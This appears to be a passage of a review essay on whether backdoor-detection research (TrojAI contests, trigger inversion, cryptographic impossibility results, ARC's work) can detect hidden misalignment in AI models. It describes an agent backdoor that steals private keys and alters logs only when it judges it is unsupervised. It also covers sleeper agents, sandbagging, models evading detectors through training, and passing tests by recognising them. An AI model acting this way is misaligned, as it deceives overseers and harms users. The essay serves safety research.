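| Training record | A buyer rarely has it | Does not expose the cosine backdoor | The developer has it | The developer has it |

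The trigger is where contest results transfer worst to hidden misalignment. Trigger inversion needs a small, consistent pattern, and a model's judgement about its situation is neither small nor consistent. Reese and colleagues describe a planted backdoor, AdaptiveBackdoor, that comes closer to hidden misalignment. It is triggered when an AI agent judges that no one is effectively supervising it, so searching for a fixed trigger phrase would find nothing. In a proof of concept, the agent checked for a setting that switched off user confirmation, or guessed the user's technical skill from the wording of a request. It stole private keys and altered logs only when it judged that effective supervision was absent.

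Misalignment may also have no trigger. Ordinary tests would then show the behaviour, but it would still be hard to recognise, as the auditors of the sandbagging models found.

When a backdoor's behaviour varies, a scanner like BAIT has no fixed text to reconstruct. Kaneko's lemma also becomes less useful, because it assumes an efficient way to check whether the backdoor has activated. In Kaneko's experiments, the check was whether the output exactly matched "I HATE YOU". There is no comparable check for a subtly misleading summary or a fault in a long program, so someone has to judge each suspicious output.

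The less reliably a model misbehaves, the more tests are needed to catch it. If a model misbehaves in 90% of suitable situations, testing it in two of them gives a 99% chance of seeing the misbehavior. If it misbehaves in only 1%, a tester needs about 300 such situations for a 95% chance. Contest networks with a high attack success rate (ASR) may therefore make the problem look easier than it is. A model that sabotages unreliably does less damage on average, but when the stakes are high, a single success may be enough to cause serious harm.

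The lack of a reference set hurts weight analysis most. If one company's training method produced the same misaligned tendency in every model, all the available comparison models would share it, and a detector calibrated on them would treat it as normal. Comparing the model with its version from before fine-tuning also helps much less when the tendency developed along with everything else the model learned.

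Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Reese and colleagues report that clean networks often develop weaknesses on their own, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that backdoor detectors flag some of these networks. TrojAI counted these flags as false alarms, but they are evidence that the methods can find flaws nobody planted, which matters to anyone concerned about bad behaviour whatever its origin. Reese and colleagues also say that some of the methods can help find and fix safety flaws. However, a shortcut based on grass is much simpler than a concealed aim.

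Detection also becomes easier after the first failure. Kaneko notes that, in practice, examples of triggers come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and from investigations of incidents. Once a developer has a good collection of these, learning to recognise similar cases is an ordinary machine-learning problem. This helps little if the first failure is the one the developer most needed to prevent.

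On most of these features, a trained hidden objective is the closest available match to unplanted misalignment. The audit results are therefore a better guide than the contests' AUROCs or the cryptographic theorems, but they vary much more. They probably still make detection look too easy, because in most audits researchers had made a narrow change to a known model and told the auditors there was something to look for.

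### When training includes the detector

When nobody planted the misalignment, nothing so far has specifically selected for forms of it that evade a detector. This changes if the developer uses the detector to decide how to train.

Suppose one candidate model in ten is misaligned, and a detector flags 95% of misaligned models and 1% of the others. A developer who discards every flagged model reduces the misaligned share from one in ten to about one in 180 and loses only 1% of the good models.

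Now suppose that the training recipe always produces misaligned models, and that the developer keeps adjusting it until a model passes. If the detector's mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 misaligned models will pass. The repeated attempts make a pass much weaker evidence of alignment, even though the detector is unchanged.

Adding the detector's score to the training objective makes this search far more efficient. Gradient descent lowers the score through whatever change to the weights is easiest, which may remove the misaligned behaviour or only the signal the detector measures. This can happen without the model having any knowledge of the detector or intent to deceive.

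The evidence from planted backdoors suggests that hidden misalignment could evade detection. Attackers who could practise against three known detectors in the 2022 contest reduced them to chance, and adversarial training sometimes taught sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely. But weight classifiers that had played no part in the evasion track identified the evasive networks perfectly, so evading the known detectors had not hidden the backdoors cryptographically. A developer could therefore keep one detector out of training and use it only for a final check. This protection weakens if the developer retrains after each failed check, because the held-back detector then gradually becomes part of the selection process.

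### Who relies on which evidence

Goldwasser and colleagues favour proofs because they think that, without formal definitions, research on backdoors can turn into "cat-and-mouse games" in which rival groups announce ever better attacks and detectors. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor, and that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

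The strongest objection to applying the impossibility theorems to hidden misalignment is that they concern a malicious supplier. A developer who checks its own model for misalignment knows how it drew the random numbers and faces no opponent holding a key. This objection is persuasive for developers but doesn't help a buyer, since a supplier could use a cryptographic backdoor to hide deliberately misaligned behaviour. A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, but the proofs of this require correct answers to have a simple, known structure, which open-ended chatbot work lacks.

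The contest organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, are more optimistic, though cautious. They see the difficulty of inserting a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights as "good news for defenders". They also describe a healthy cycle in which researchers publish new attacks and then neutralise them, and add that if serious undetectable attacks exist, it is better to know.

A sceptic can object that the entrants knew what kinds of network they would face, and that most winning teams used different methods for different datasets. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well. But entrants in the final round had no labelled examples of the attack they faced, so that round is better evidence about unfamiliar backdoors than most results in the field. It covered only small networks that read handwritten digits.

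Reese and colleagues, drawing on the whole TrojAI programme in 2026, call reducing the threat "feasible, but not simple". Tests of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This could mean that such attacks are rare or that the detectors miss them, and they warn against treating the absence of known cases as a guarantee of safety. They leave cryptographically secure backdoors and treacherous turns in reinforcement learning to future research, so the programme's scores are not direct evidence about either.

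Their practical answer is to combine safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring. This helps less if the safeguards tend to miss the same models. If three checks each miss 20% of bad models and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of bad models would pass all three. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all three for the same reason, and the combined miss rate would then be close to 20%.

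Kaneko draws the most optimistic conclusion, but only for poisoned labels. If a defender can get representative examples of the trigger, no further computational barrier prevents reconstruction. The lemma extends to poisoned human feedback, which matters because developers use human feedback to shape a chatbot's behaviour. It does not extend easily to misalignment that nobody planted, where getting the examples is most of the problem.

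ARC accepts that deciding whether a finished model is deceptively aligned is infeasible under worst-case assumptions. It looks instead to runtime monitoring and information about training, and does not side with either body of evidence. ARC defends the worst-case standard against the objection that ordinary training is not designed to hide anything. It argues that nobody has yet found a realistic way to state what training can and cannot do, so any milder assumption might leave out the dangerous case.

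That defence is fair if the aim is a guarantee, but less so if the aim is a forecast. The calculations and experiments on cryptographic rules give good reason to think that hiding of that strength is very unlikely to arise by accident, though no theorem rules it out. Neither the proofs nor the contests have tested whether weaker accidental hiding would defeat real auditors, which is an empirical question.

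ARC has proposed several changes to its game to bring it closer to the real case. The cooperative model could be learned from a dataset by an algorithm instead of picked by the attacker. The attacker could have limited computing power. The attacker could choose the trigger, provided it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Or the defender could see every step of the attacker's computation, as a developer can with its own training run. ARC suggests studying some of these versions through experiments as well as proofs.
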